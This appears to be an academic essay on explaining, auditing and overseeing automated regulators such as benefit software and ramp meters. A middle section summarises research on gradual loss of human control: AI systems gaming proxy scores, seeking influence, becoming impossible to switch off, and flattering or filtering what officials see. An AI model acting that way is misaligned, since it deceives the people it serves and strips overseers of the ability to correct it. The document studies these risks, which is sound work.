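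Planning and objecting call for different explanations. To plan, a teacher needs to know what generally causes better results. To object, she needs the rule and the reasons for it, because a bare fact about her case may mean nothing to her. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, whom employers turned down for a series of low-skill jobs after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known what to do with the same information.

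In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that explanations are needed mainly because the public has to be able to tell whether officials have authority for what they do. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority. He thinks officials also lack authority when they exercise power through software nobody can explain. In his view, they owe an explanation mainly to the political community as a whole, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. It has to cover the rule, the data behind it, who authorised it and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed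 the decision.

The two accounts differ when an unauthorised rule happens to produce the right answer. A claimant who was not entitled to a benefit may have no complaint about losing it, but on Lazar's view the rest of the public can still complain that the rule was unauthorised. His account also covers rules that no claimant ever questions.

### Testing the premises

Together, these arguments support the following case:

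1. A delegated regulator exercises power over people when it can take something important from them and they cannot avoid it.
2. Such power is legitimate only if the people under it, and the public that authorised it, can check and dispute its use.
3. They can do so only if they can obtain reasons and take an objection to somebody who is able to change the decision or the rule.
4. The benefits of providing this justify the cost.
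5. Whoever runs such a regulator therefore owes the governed reasons and a way to object.

The premise about power limits where the case applies. Vredenburgh applies her right only where the stakes are high and people cannot realistically opt out. This excludes an extra minute at a ramp meter and most of what a grid controller does, since small changes in a power station's output take nothing from anyone. In a severe shortage, however, automatic relays may cut off whole districts within seconds, following a plan that engineers drew up earlier. Nobody could give reasons in that time, and the relays make no judgement about any household. But residents can reasonably ask why their district is first on the list, so the grid's operators owe them reasons for the plan. A benefit agency may also owe people reasons for each decision.

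A relay can act alone while a person remains responsible for the plan. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a human must stay answerable for a "non-delegable core" of decisions, however capable the machine, because governing authority requires it.

The most contested premise is that people must be able to check power. Lazar holds that people do not enjoy equality if they cannot tell whether an institution is treating them as equals. This seems too strong, because an official who decides fairly in secret has still decided fairly. Lazar replies that equality is a relationship, which depends partly on how the people in it understand it. He also argues, more modestly, that people who don't know how an institution decides must allow for a substantial chance that it decides unreliably. This claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open whether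 a good record of results could reassure people as well as knowing how the institution decides would.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, favours judging automated systems by their outcomes, partly because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from them. The public would learn a good deal from published error rates, but a claimant who learns that a system is right 98 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether it was right about her. She needs information about her own case and somebody to take it to. As Vredenburgh points out, an explanation cannot overturn a refusal without an appeals process, and people get little use from an appeals process if they don't know whether they should appeal.

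Whether a person needs the reasons for the decision in her own case, or only the reasons for the rule, depends on what she already knows. An Australian scheme for recovering benefit overpayments spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. This credited seasonal workers with earnings in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case. They already knew what they had earned. The woman in Colorado could have read every rule in the software and still not known what the caseworker had typed, so she also needed the record of what was entered. An agency need not send such a record to everyone, and Lazar asks only that it be able to explain a decision when asked.

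The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* puts even more weight on the rule. It recommends that democracies look mainly at the policy a system embeds, including how it distributes resources and respect, rather than at whether it violates somebody's rights. Such a review would probably have found the question about begging sooner than a series of appeals, but it would not have given the woman her food stamps.

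### Cost and gaming

American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes a person by weighing the person's interest, and the errors that more procedure would prevent, against the cost to the government. Citron argues that this test works badly for software. If an expert would charge $100,000 to trace a fault that costs one claimant $3,000 a year, a court that considers only her case will refuse to require it. But if the same fault affects 5,000 people, finding it is worth $15 million a year. Citron wants courts to count those other cases. She adds that the costs of audit trails and testing are mostly fixed, so they grow little as the number of decisions rises.

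Explanations also have to be usable. A short one may leave out what matters, while a full one may be too complicated for most people and too expensive to tailor to each of them. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, together with experts who can apply it to a person's case at no charge. Caseworkers used to do some of this. When Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and could no longer call anyone to find out which paper or signature was missing.

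Danaher warns that relying on experts replaces rule by algorithm with rule by the few people who understand the algorithms. This danger is real if the experts work for the agency, but smaller if they work for the claimant, as a defence lawyer works for a defendant, because they then have a reason to look for mistakes.

Some systems are too complex for even an expert to describe accurately. Vredenburgh would rule out such a system where the stakes are high, it imposes harms or distributes entitlements, and people have no chance to understand how to comply. If the opaque system were also more accurate than the alternative, ruling it out would mean accepting more wrong decisions so that people can understand how decisions are made. Critics also object that requiring reasons holds machines to a higher standard than officials.

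The other practical objection is that people who know a rule can technically comply with it while defeating its purpose. Danaher reports that Citron and Frank Pasquale, in later work on credit scoring, dismissed this worry because they saw no credible evidence for it. But the worry can't be dismissed in general, since spammers adapt to filters and tax evaders would benefit from knowing what triggers an audit.

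A better reply is that much apparent gaming is compliance. Colorado's software wrongly excluded phone bills from household expenses when it calculated food stamps. A claimant who learns that phone bills count and submits hers is using the rule as intended. Vredenburgh adds that the problem is often a poor proxy. If a ranking measures student welfare by recreational facilities, universities can build gyms without making students better off. She would tell people what actually causes the desired result, so that they have a reason to work on that.

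This does not help a tax authority, whose audit triggers are clues to evasion and lose their value once evaders know them. The authority can still publish what counts as income and show the triggers only to independent inspectors. An audit only starts an inquiry, and a taxpayer who then receives a bill can demand the reasons for it. The American "No Fly" list is a harder case because being flagged is itself the penalty. Citron accepts that security may justify keeping the list's code, and even advance notice, from the public, and she suggests giving test data to independent advisory boards. But the secrecy that stops a terrorist from evading the list also stops an innocent traveller from finding out what to disprove.

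## The case for judging a regulator by its results

Some philosophers and social scientists think that counting a system's mistakes matters more than explaining how it reaches its decisions. In their view, society should test what a regulator does, much as it tests a drug, and need not understand how it works inside. For example, even if an agency has to keep its no-fly list secret, it could let an outsider count how often the list stops the wrong traveller.

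### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued for judging medical treatments by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. Patients would have gained nothing by waiting for an explanation.

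Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until a series of trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

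London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so a careful test is often more reliable than the theory behind a treatment. He concludes that hospitals should not prefer a simpler diagnostic system to a more accurate one unless patients gain something that makes up for the extra mistakes. An experienced doctor's judgement is also hard to inspect, and London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods.

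Social policy is more like medicine than bridge-building, because nobody has a complete theory of what a benefit penalty does to a family. But London attaches conditions that a government could easily forget. He wants hospitals to use each system only for the task it was tested on. He also wants trials that compare it with existing practice and measure what happens to patients, and further audits as circumstances change. An agency that tests its software on old files and then launches it nationwide has not met these conditions.

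One of London's examples shows why testing a system on past records is not enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the score to allocate intensive care could have withheld it from the people it was saving. Caruana's team preferred less accurate models in which they could correct the weight on asthma. London replies that the network predicted something other than what the hospital would need to know, and that people should test a system on the decision it will make. He is right, but a trial might have revealed the problem through patients' deaths, whereas a doctor who could read the model might have noticed it beforehand. So even someone who cares only about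 results has a reason to inspect how a system works.

The evidence that explanations improve results is mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, cite experiments in which clearer models did not improve users' decisions. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. After reviewing the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A delegated regulator acts autonomously, so this finding counts against applying London's argument to it directly.

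### Officials are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) extends the comparison from doctors to judges, lenders and officials. These people can give reasons for their decisions, but the reasons may not be what moved them. A lender may favour a well-groomed applicant within seconds of meeting him. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

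Zerilli and colleagues object to a double standard in which machines must reveal their inner workings while people need only give reasons. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Nobody asks a judge to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think a machine should give the kind of explanation a person would. For example, a driver might learn from an insurer's software that she would have qualified for the lowest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

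They would make the amount of checking depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. Certification before use might be enough for a system that recommends films, while parole decisions would need regular independent reviews of performance. They accept one reason for asking more of machines. If machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could reasonably hold them to that higher level.

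People may ask more of machines partly because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones (reported in Young, 2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people know roughly what mistakes and prejudices to expect from one another. AI systems learn from very different data, change quickly and may discriminate in unfamiliar ways. Hill concludes that AI systems should meet a higher standard of transparency because they are less stable and uniform than human minds.

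This objection applies more to machine learning than to a short fixed formula, which is more predictable than any official. It is also as much a reason for closer testing as for transparency. But it does expose a weakness in testing. An auditor who checks caseworkers for racial prejudice knows which groups to compare, while one who checks a new kind of software may not know what to test for.

### Watching from outside

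Online platforms also differ from medicines because they keep changing, while an aspirin tablet contains the same drug every year. Rieder and Hofmann (2020) argue in *Towards platform observability* that "opening the black box" would therefore achieve little. In a spam filter that learns from its users, every word of an email contributes to the result, so nobody can trace the decision to one factor. YouTube uses one model to select hundreds of videos and another to rank them, and both learn from users' behaviour. An inspector who examined the code once would still not know what people were seeing, and the findings would soon be out of date.

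Rieder and Hofmann propose observability instead, so that outsiders can follow a platform as it changes. German petrol stations already have to report their prices to a federal office in real time, and drivers can compare the prices through apps. Outsiders can also collect data themselves. Before Germany's 2017 election, 4,500 volunteers helped researchers record Google's results for searches on parties and candidates. But companies can obstruct such work. In 2020 Facebook demanded that researchers at New York University stop a project that used volunteers' browsers to study how it targeted advertising. Rieder and Hofmann therefore want a legal right to data, and permanent institutions with the skills to use it.

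Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, applies the idea to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which combines duties to explain algorithms with newer rules on access to data. Leerssen notes that it is hard to decide what researchers should see, because social media mix public and private conversation. This problem would be worse for a benefit agency, whose results include people's incomes and illnesses.

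### Objecting without understanding

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, argues that people can contest a decision without knowing how a system reached it. For example, if a pension office's software stops a man's payments because it lists him as dead, he can go to the office with his passport.

Walmsley suggests that a person could review disputed decisions, that developers could ask users during testing whether a system seems accurate and fair, and that a learning system could treat successful challenges as errors to avoid. But human review takes time, and reviewers have their own biases. A defendant would presumably always say that his risk score was too high, so Walmsley suggests that the system could learn instead from how often parole boards override its advice.

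The pensioner can prove a fact that settles the matter, but a prisoner with an 80 per cent risk of reoffending cannot, because the score is a forecast. If the parole board keeps him in prison, he also loses the chance to show that he would not have reoffended. Walmsley observes that discrimination against a group can show up in statistics, while an unfair decision about one person is harder to confirm because somebody can usually find a plausible justification for it. The prisoner may therefore need either the reasons for his score or evidence of how the system treats people like him.

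### What an average can hide

Suppose that an agency's software decides a million people's benefit claims, and an auditor picks 1,000 of the decisions at random. Experts re-examine them and find 20 mistakes, an error rate of 2 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.009

so the true rate is probably within about 0.9 percentage points of 2 per cent. This seems reassuring. But the same result could come from a system that treats a minority very badly, such as claimants with irregular earnings:

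| Claimants | Share of all claimants | Error rate | Expected number in sample | Expected mistakes in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 5% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 95% | About 1% | 950 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

Among the million claimants, 50,000 have irregular earnings, and the software gets 10,000 of their cases wrong. A larger random sample would measure the average more precisely, but it would not reveal this problem unless somebody examined the groups separately.

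If the auditor looks at people with irregular earnings separately, ten mistakes in 50 cases is clearly too many, since a 1 per cent error rate would usually produce one or none. But 50 cases are too few to measure the group's error rate well, because the margin of error is about 11 points. Checking 500 people with irregular earnings and 500 others would cut that margin to about 3.5 points. If the auditor then weighted the two groups by size, the overall estimate would be as precise as before.

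It is harder to find out which group to check. A comparison of men and women would miss a fault that affects people with irregular earnings if both were equally likely to have them, and the files might not record how regularly people earn. The auditor cannot try every comparison either, because about five in every hundred would look suspicious by chance at the usual threshold, and every suspicious result would need a check on new cases. Complaints can help, because people who suffer from the same fault may describe it before the auditor has a category for it. Outcome testing therefore needs some of the complaint procedures it might seem to replace.

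A useful test also has to weigh mistakes by how serious they are, since overpaying someone by £5 matters less than stopping their rent money. It has to look for mistakes that would normally go undetected, such as a lender rejecting an applicant who would have repaid. And it has to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise, as Minnesota did in 2000 when it switched off its ramp meters for several weeks.

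### The person who was wronged

A better breakdown of the errors still doesn't help a woman whose payments the software has wrongly stopped. Supporters of outcome testing can reply that correcting mistakes is a result too. If two agencies' systems each make 20,000 mistakes, and one agency corrects 18,000 of them within a week while the other takes a year to correct as many, the first has done better.

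On this reply, though, her appeal matters only for its effect on the total. Suppose the agency could close its appeals office, spend the money on better software and cut lasting mistakes from 2,000 to 1,500. Someone who counted only mistakes would close the office, leaving the remaining 1,500 people with nowhere to appeal. But anyone who thinks the agency owes each of them an answer would keep it open, even if that meant 500 more mistakes. A more accurate count would not settle this disagreement, though an agency could avoid it by paying for both the office and the software.

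### Who chooses the measure

Whoever chooses the measure can also decide whether a system passes. Suppose software flags benefit claims as fraudulent in two districts, and investigators later establish which claims really were:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 60 | 180 |
| Flagged but honest | 40 | 120 |
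| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 4.4% | 17.1% |

The agency can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both districts and that the software catches the same share of fraud in each. But an honest person in District B is almost four times as likely to be accused as an honest person in District A. Zerilli and colleagues point out that many definitions of fairness conflict in this way, and that this limits human decision-makers as well as algorithms. A similar comparison caused a controversy over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Walmsley reports that journalists found that, among people who did not reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as white people to be rated higher risk.

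Access to the underlying data at least lets critics calculate other measures when an agency publishes only the one that makes it look best. People still have to decide which measure should count. Rieder and Hofmann propose judging platforms by the public interest, but they acknowledge that people have to keep negotiating what that means. In the fraud example, the agency could protect honest people in District B by flagging fewer claims there, but it would then catch less of the fraud. Residents of both districts have a stake in that choice, and they can take part in it only if the agency tells them about it.

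## The case that society can lose control even when each system is checked

An auditor who re-examines benefit decisions or compares two districts checks one system at a time. Some researchers think people could lose control of a society even if every system passed such checks. They worry about the combined effect of many systems that optimize proxies for their intended goals, react to one another and take over the work that once made institutions depend on people.

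### Patching the proxies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of his account is a slow decline in which AI systems do roughly what their owners asked. He thought the usual image of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its creators, was probably wrong.

The decline starts with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Suppose a city wants safe streets, but its police can only count reported crimes. Machine learning tries many things and keeps whatever raises a score, so it is better at cutting reported crime than at making people safe. For example, it might make the online reporting form so tedious that victims give up on filing reports.

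For a while, people fix these problems as they find them. The city simplifies the form and adds a victim survey to the target. Christiano expected better proxies and case-by-case restrictions to work at first.

As the systems multiply and adjust to one another, people find it too hard to work out the next fix, so they automate that too. The new system also learns by trial and error and needs its own score, perhaps the number of complaints about policing over five years. O'Reilly wanted people to carry out the periodic review, but it has become another feedback loop that relies on a proxy.

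Eventually nobody can tell whether things are going well. Crime is down, and national income, reported life satisfaction and approval of the legislature are up, but people's lives may still be getting worse. Anyone who wants to check has to rely on information that the same systems collect and summarise. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals would also oppose a large-scale repair. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because they would have no alternative to the automated system and it would be powerful enough to stop them.

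In the second, more violent part of his account, some systems learn to seek influence for its own sake. A war or cyberattack then makes many of them fail at once, after which people cannot get rid of them. But people could lose control through the slow decline alone, and they might even prosper during it. In a later exchange under the post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Christiano accepted that his argument was compatible with people benefiting enormously from AI.

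*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that the slow decline requires the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals to be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. People already have such a gap, as when police chiefs under pressure manipulate crime figures. A much larger one is plausible but not obvious, because a system that can read 10,000 victims' statements in an hour might also give the city a better measure of safety than it has ever had.

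Carl Shulman, commenting on the original post, doubted that a society would stay in the halfway state for long. He argued that people would use their AI systems to find and reverse the damage if the systems were fairly trustworthy, and would soon lose nearly all control if they were not. Christiano agreed that the slow phase might be brief, and thought it more likely than not that people would avoid catastrophe.

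### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a similar story about companies, which he called the "production web". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version that Critch published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023. A company that automates its management can act faster than one where people approve each order. It then prefers to deal with other automated companies because they respond as quickly. Companies that keep people in charge lose business until they automate too.

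In the end, automated companies supply one another with everything they need. They have no commercial reason to protect people, who are neither their workers nor their main customers, and their operations eventually become harmful. People see the danger but never agree on when to slow down or by how much. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually give up control in a way that led to its extinction. That figure is a personal judgement. The story explains how this could happen but does not show that it is likely.

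Living standards might not give any warning. Suppose households account for 70 of every 100 units of spending, roughly their present share in the United States, and their spending grows by 3 per cent a year. Suppose also that the other 30 units are trade among automated companies, which grows by 20 per cent a year:

| Year | Household spending | Spending among automated companies | Household share |
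|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 94 | 186 | 34% |
| 20 | 126 | 1,150 | 10% |

After twenty years, households buy 80 per cent more than before, but companies earn 90 per cent of their revenue from other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". The disempowerment becomes absolute if automated companies can outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can no longer afford necessities.

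One objection is that as long as people own companies, the profits belong to people, who can spend them as they like. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's comparison to England's landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership may therefore not preserve influence, although the aristocrats lost theirs to other people and did not go hungry.

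### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give a more general reason to worry. People control institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on people, and the paper argues that this dependence matters more.

Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Workers spend those wages, which gives other companies a reason to please them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives them a reason to run schools and keep the public reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Ideas depend on people too, since a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to die out with them.

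With automation, companies, governments and ideologies could stop needing people. If machines do the work, companies do not have to pay people. A government that taxes the machines' profits can neglect its citizens, and one with automated police does not have to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could keep a harmful ideology going even if it destroyed its human followers.

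The nearest historical evidence is mixed. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Strong institutions can apparently last after a state loses some of the need for its citizens that helped create them, although Norway never stopped needing its workers. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most of them have stopped working, yet many governments treat them well, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working relatives and that human officials count the votes. No society has yet tested how well voting protects people when neither is true.

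### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if automation destroyed wages, using the state to correct the economy would move the problem from one institution to the other. The state could tax the companies and pay everyone an income, but a government that once depended on its citizens' taxes would then have citizens who depended on its payments. It would gain power over them while losing its own reasons to look after them.

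Efforts to limit automation or regulate AI systems rely on institutions that automation is weakening. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against limits and to persuade the public that limits are unnecessary. The tobacco industry influenced both policy and public attitudes in this way for decades. If people then got most of their news and companionship from AI systems, they might not ask politicians for limits at all. The state could regulate what those systems tell people, but that would give it more control over what voters hear.

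The early effects of automation could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise in the first years, then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers would have little reason to object while their pay was rising. Meanwhile, young people might stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make those jobs harder to return to people later.

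Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose influence over society even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

### Where responsibility goes

People can correct an institution only if news of the harm it causes reaches someone who can act on it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British economist and writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement that breaks this connection an "accountability sink". For example, when an airline cancels a flight, passengers complain to the gate agent, who must follow company policy and cannot change it. They never meet the manager who wrote the policy. Davies draws on Stafford Beer's cybernetics, which would describe the complaint as a signal that never reaches the level able to respond.

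A delegated regulator can easily become such a sink. A claimant who loses a benefit complains to a caseworker, who blames the software. The agency that bought the software blames the supplier, and the supplier points out that it built what the agency ordered.

In Davies's example, nobody who could change the policy has to face the passengers. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes a different arrangement, in which someone visibly in charge approves decisions that an intermediary has already shaped. Niu takes three cases from Chinese imperial history:

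- **Scoring:** Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. The others learned that agreeing with him was safer than telling the emperor the truth.
- **Routing:** After a rebellion, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could hold back news of a famine until he had approved a campaign, without forging a word.
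- **Drafting:** The first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep power for himself. There was too much paperwork for one ruler, so secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but approving it took far less effort.

Niu finds the same three powers in AI systems that help officials decide. A model trained on users' approval may give officials the answers they want to hear. A search tool determines which documents they see, and a language model generates the draft. The official still signs the draft and takes the blame if it is wrong. Niu calls this position a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's phrase, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an American court penalised a lawyer who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

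Niu tested part of the theory by comparing ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether a public database recorded any AI failure in a country that year. The main predictor was the country's score the previous year on the United Nations' index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient was −1.004, so a country whose index rose by 0.1 was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a recorded failure. With a standard error of 0.498, the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A different statistical method gave a result significant at the 5 per cent level, but it could use only six of the countries. The index did not predict how many failures the database recorded per million inhabitants.

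Niu interprets the pattern as a sign that digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but acknowledges that the data cannot show whether a government hides its failures or has fewer of them. The database also covers AI failures in general, including those of private companies, while the index measures government websites and services. Because the United Nations publishes the index only every two years, the 80 country-years contain fewer than 80 independent readings. The study is better evidence that a low count of reported failures is hard to interpret than that governments have lost control.

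The three historical cases support the theory more strongly, but they were chosen to illustrate a mechanism and cannot show how often it operates. They do suggest a practical remedy. Niu wants AI systems to log the documents they found but left out, with a reason for each, so that a reviewer could see whether one side's evidence is repeatedly omitted. Niu also wants forced pauses before important approvals. Public authorities would probably have to require these pauses, since companies that compete on speed have little reason to slow down.

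### AI as one more opaque regulator

The political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors think much of this is familiar. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, makes a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A price sums up the conditions of production in one number, and a census puts millions of lives into a few categories. Any simplification loses information, and the choice of what to lose helps some people at the expense of others.

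One example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to lift the whole batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. People gamed opaque proxies like these grades long before such proxies were automated, and they have done the same under pension and market rules.

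Farrell's group expects AI to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones. Chinese leaders, for instance, have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, and the officials have learned to inflate them. If leaders asked a language model to assess officials instead, the officials could fill its sources with flattering documents. Officials would still be trying to mislead leaders, and either side might gain from the change. In Christiano's account, by contrast, the systems eventually outpace everyone trying to correct them.

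The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues that bureaucracies do more than carry out orders, because officials at every level have to weigh goals that have no common measure, such as quick help for the unemployed against a lasting economic recovery. Software that optimises a number cannot determine how much each goal should count. This is a good reason to doubt that automation would make government simply obedient to its leaders. It is less reassuring about loss of control, since a system could weigh the goals badly without anyone having decided how to weigh them.

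In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt and for people to stay in control. They compare it to electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. This argument would weaken if organisations handed over important decisions to AI within a few years, but Farrell's point about simplification would hold at any speed.

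To both arguments, Kulveit and colleagues reply that markets and bureaucracies may be opaque, but they have always consisted of people, who could refuse an order, leak a document or stop buying. The continuity view shows that people can live with regulators they do not understand, but not that they can live with regulators that run without them. Still, dependence on people has sometimes been a weak safeguard. People staffed every level of the system in Maoist China, yet Farrell's group recalls that provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain that was not surplus, and more than 30 million people starved.

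### Whether people would push back

*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) instead criticizes gradual scenarios for relying almost entirely on self-reinforcing mechanisms, in which each loss leads to another. Jedlička thinks they leave out the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse the process, such as protest, political conflict and differences between countries. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also suggests that fear of advanced AI could provoke a political upheaval, or "social singularity", that redirects the technology before it arrives.

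The criticism is fair, but strikes work because employers need the strikers. Resistance may therefore weaken as automation advances, and a small model with invented numbers shows why that matters. Let e stand for how far institutions have drifted from what people want, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year automation adds d points, and resistance removes a share k of the existing drift:

e(t+1) = e(t) + d − k e(t)

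Let k be society's correction strength. If k stays at 0.5, the drift settles at 24 points when d is 12 and at 26 when d is 13. Suppose instead that people lose influence as the drift grows, so that k = 0.5 × (1 − e/100). Resistance can then remove at most 12.5 points a year, when the drift is 50.

| Year | Drift if automation adds 12 points a year | Drift if automation adds 13 points a year |
|---|---|---|
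| 10 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| 20 | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| 30 | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| 40 | 39.8 | 58.4 |
| 50 | 39.9 | 73.6 |

At 12 points a year, the drift levels off at 40. At 13, it seems to level off for decades, then speeds up and passes 100 in year 55. Jedlička is right that a scenario without k leaves out something important. Kulveit and colleagues' argument still holds if k falls as people become less necessary, but nobody has measured whether k does fall.

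### Observations that would favour each side

Some of the disagreement is about facts that governments and researchers could collect:

| What to observe | Favours the loss-of-control view if | Favours the continuity view if |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures compared with independent checks, such as door-to-door surveys | The gap widens as agencies automate | The gap stays about the same |
| Countries where wages fall as a share of national income | Governments cut schooling, benefits or political rights | Governments keep or extend them |
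| Withdrawal of automated systems that have done harm | It takes longer as dependence grows | It stays about as quick |
| Strikes and protests in heavily automated industries | They stop winning concessions | They still win them |
| Re-examination of random decisions in countries with few recorded failures | Experts find as many mistakes as elsewhere | Experts find fewer mistakes |

The random re-examination would address Niu's problem because it doesn't depend on complaints. Small experiments with teams of AI agents can also test whether systems that behave well alone cause harm together.

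Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. These figures would measure how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. An agency could test that by switching a system off for a week and seeing whether its staff can still do the work. Minnesota managed without its ramp meters during its test, but a benefits agency that had dismissed its caseworkers might not be able to pay anyone.

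## Roads, flood barriers and power grids: regulation with a physical target

Automatic regulation should work best when its target is physical. Instruments can measure traffic, water levels and voltage directly, and storms, unlike people, don't adapt to evade a rule. Ramp meters in Minnesota and a flood barrier near Rotterdam have mostly worked as their designers intended. The power grid of Spain and Portugal usually does too, but in April 2025 it collapsed within seconds while many of its automatic devices were following their settings.

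### Minnesota switches off its ramp meters

By 2000, Minnesota's transport department had about 430 ramp meters on some 210 miles of motorway around Minneapolis and St Paul. In Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring*, the transport researcher David Levinson recalls that waits at some ramps exceeded 20 minutes. The department's engineers judged the system by the volume and speed of motorway traffic and did not consider ramp waits an important measure. Their chief told a newspaper that drivers with long waits and no faster route might change jobs or move house. The state legislature ordered the meters switched off, although the engineers thought this would be "catastrophic".

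Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) describes the test. The consultants who ran it collected data for five weeks with the meters working. The department then set every meter to flashing yellow from 16 October to 8 December. The consultants ignored the first week, while drivers adjusted, and collected data for another five weeks. They concentrated on four representative corridors. Traffic cameras, incident crews and message signs operated as usual throughout, so the meters were the only part of the traffic system that changed.

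| Peak-period measure | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Average motorway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph |
| Time to drive a test section of about nine miles | 10.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Standard deviation of that time | 2.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Vehicles per corridor | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Time spent on the ramp | 2.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Crashes on all metered motorways | 261 | 476 |

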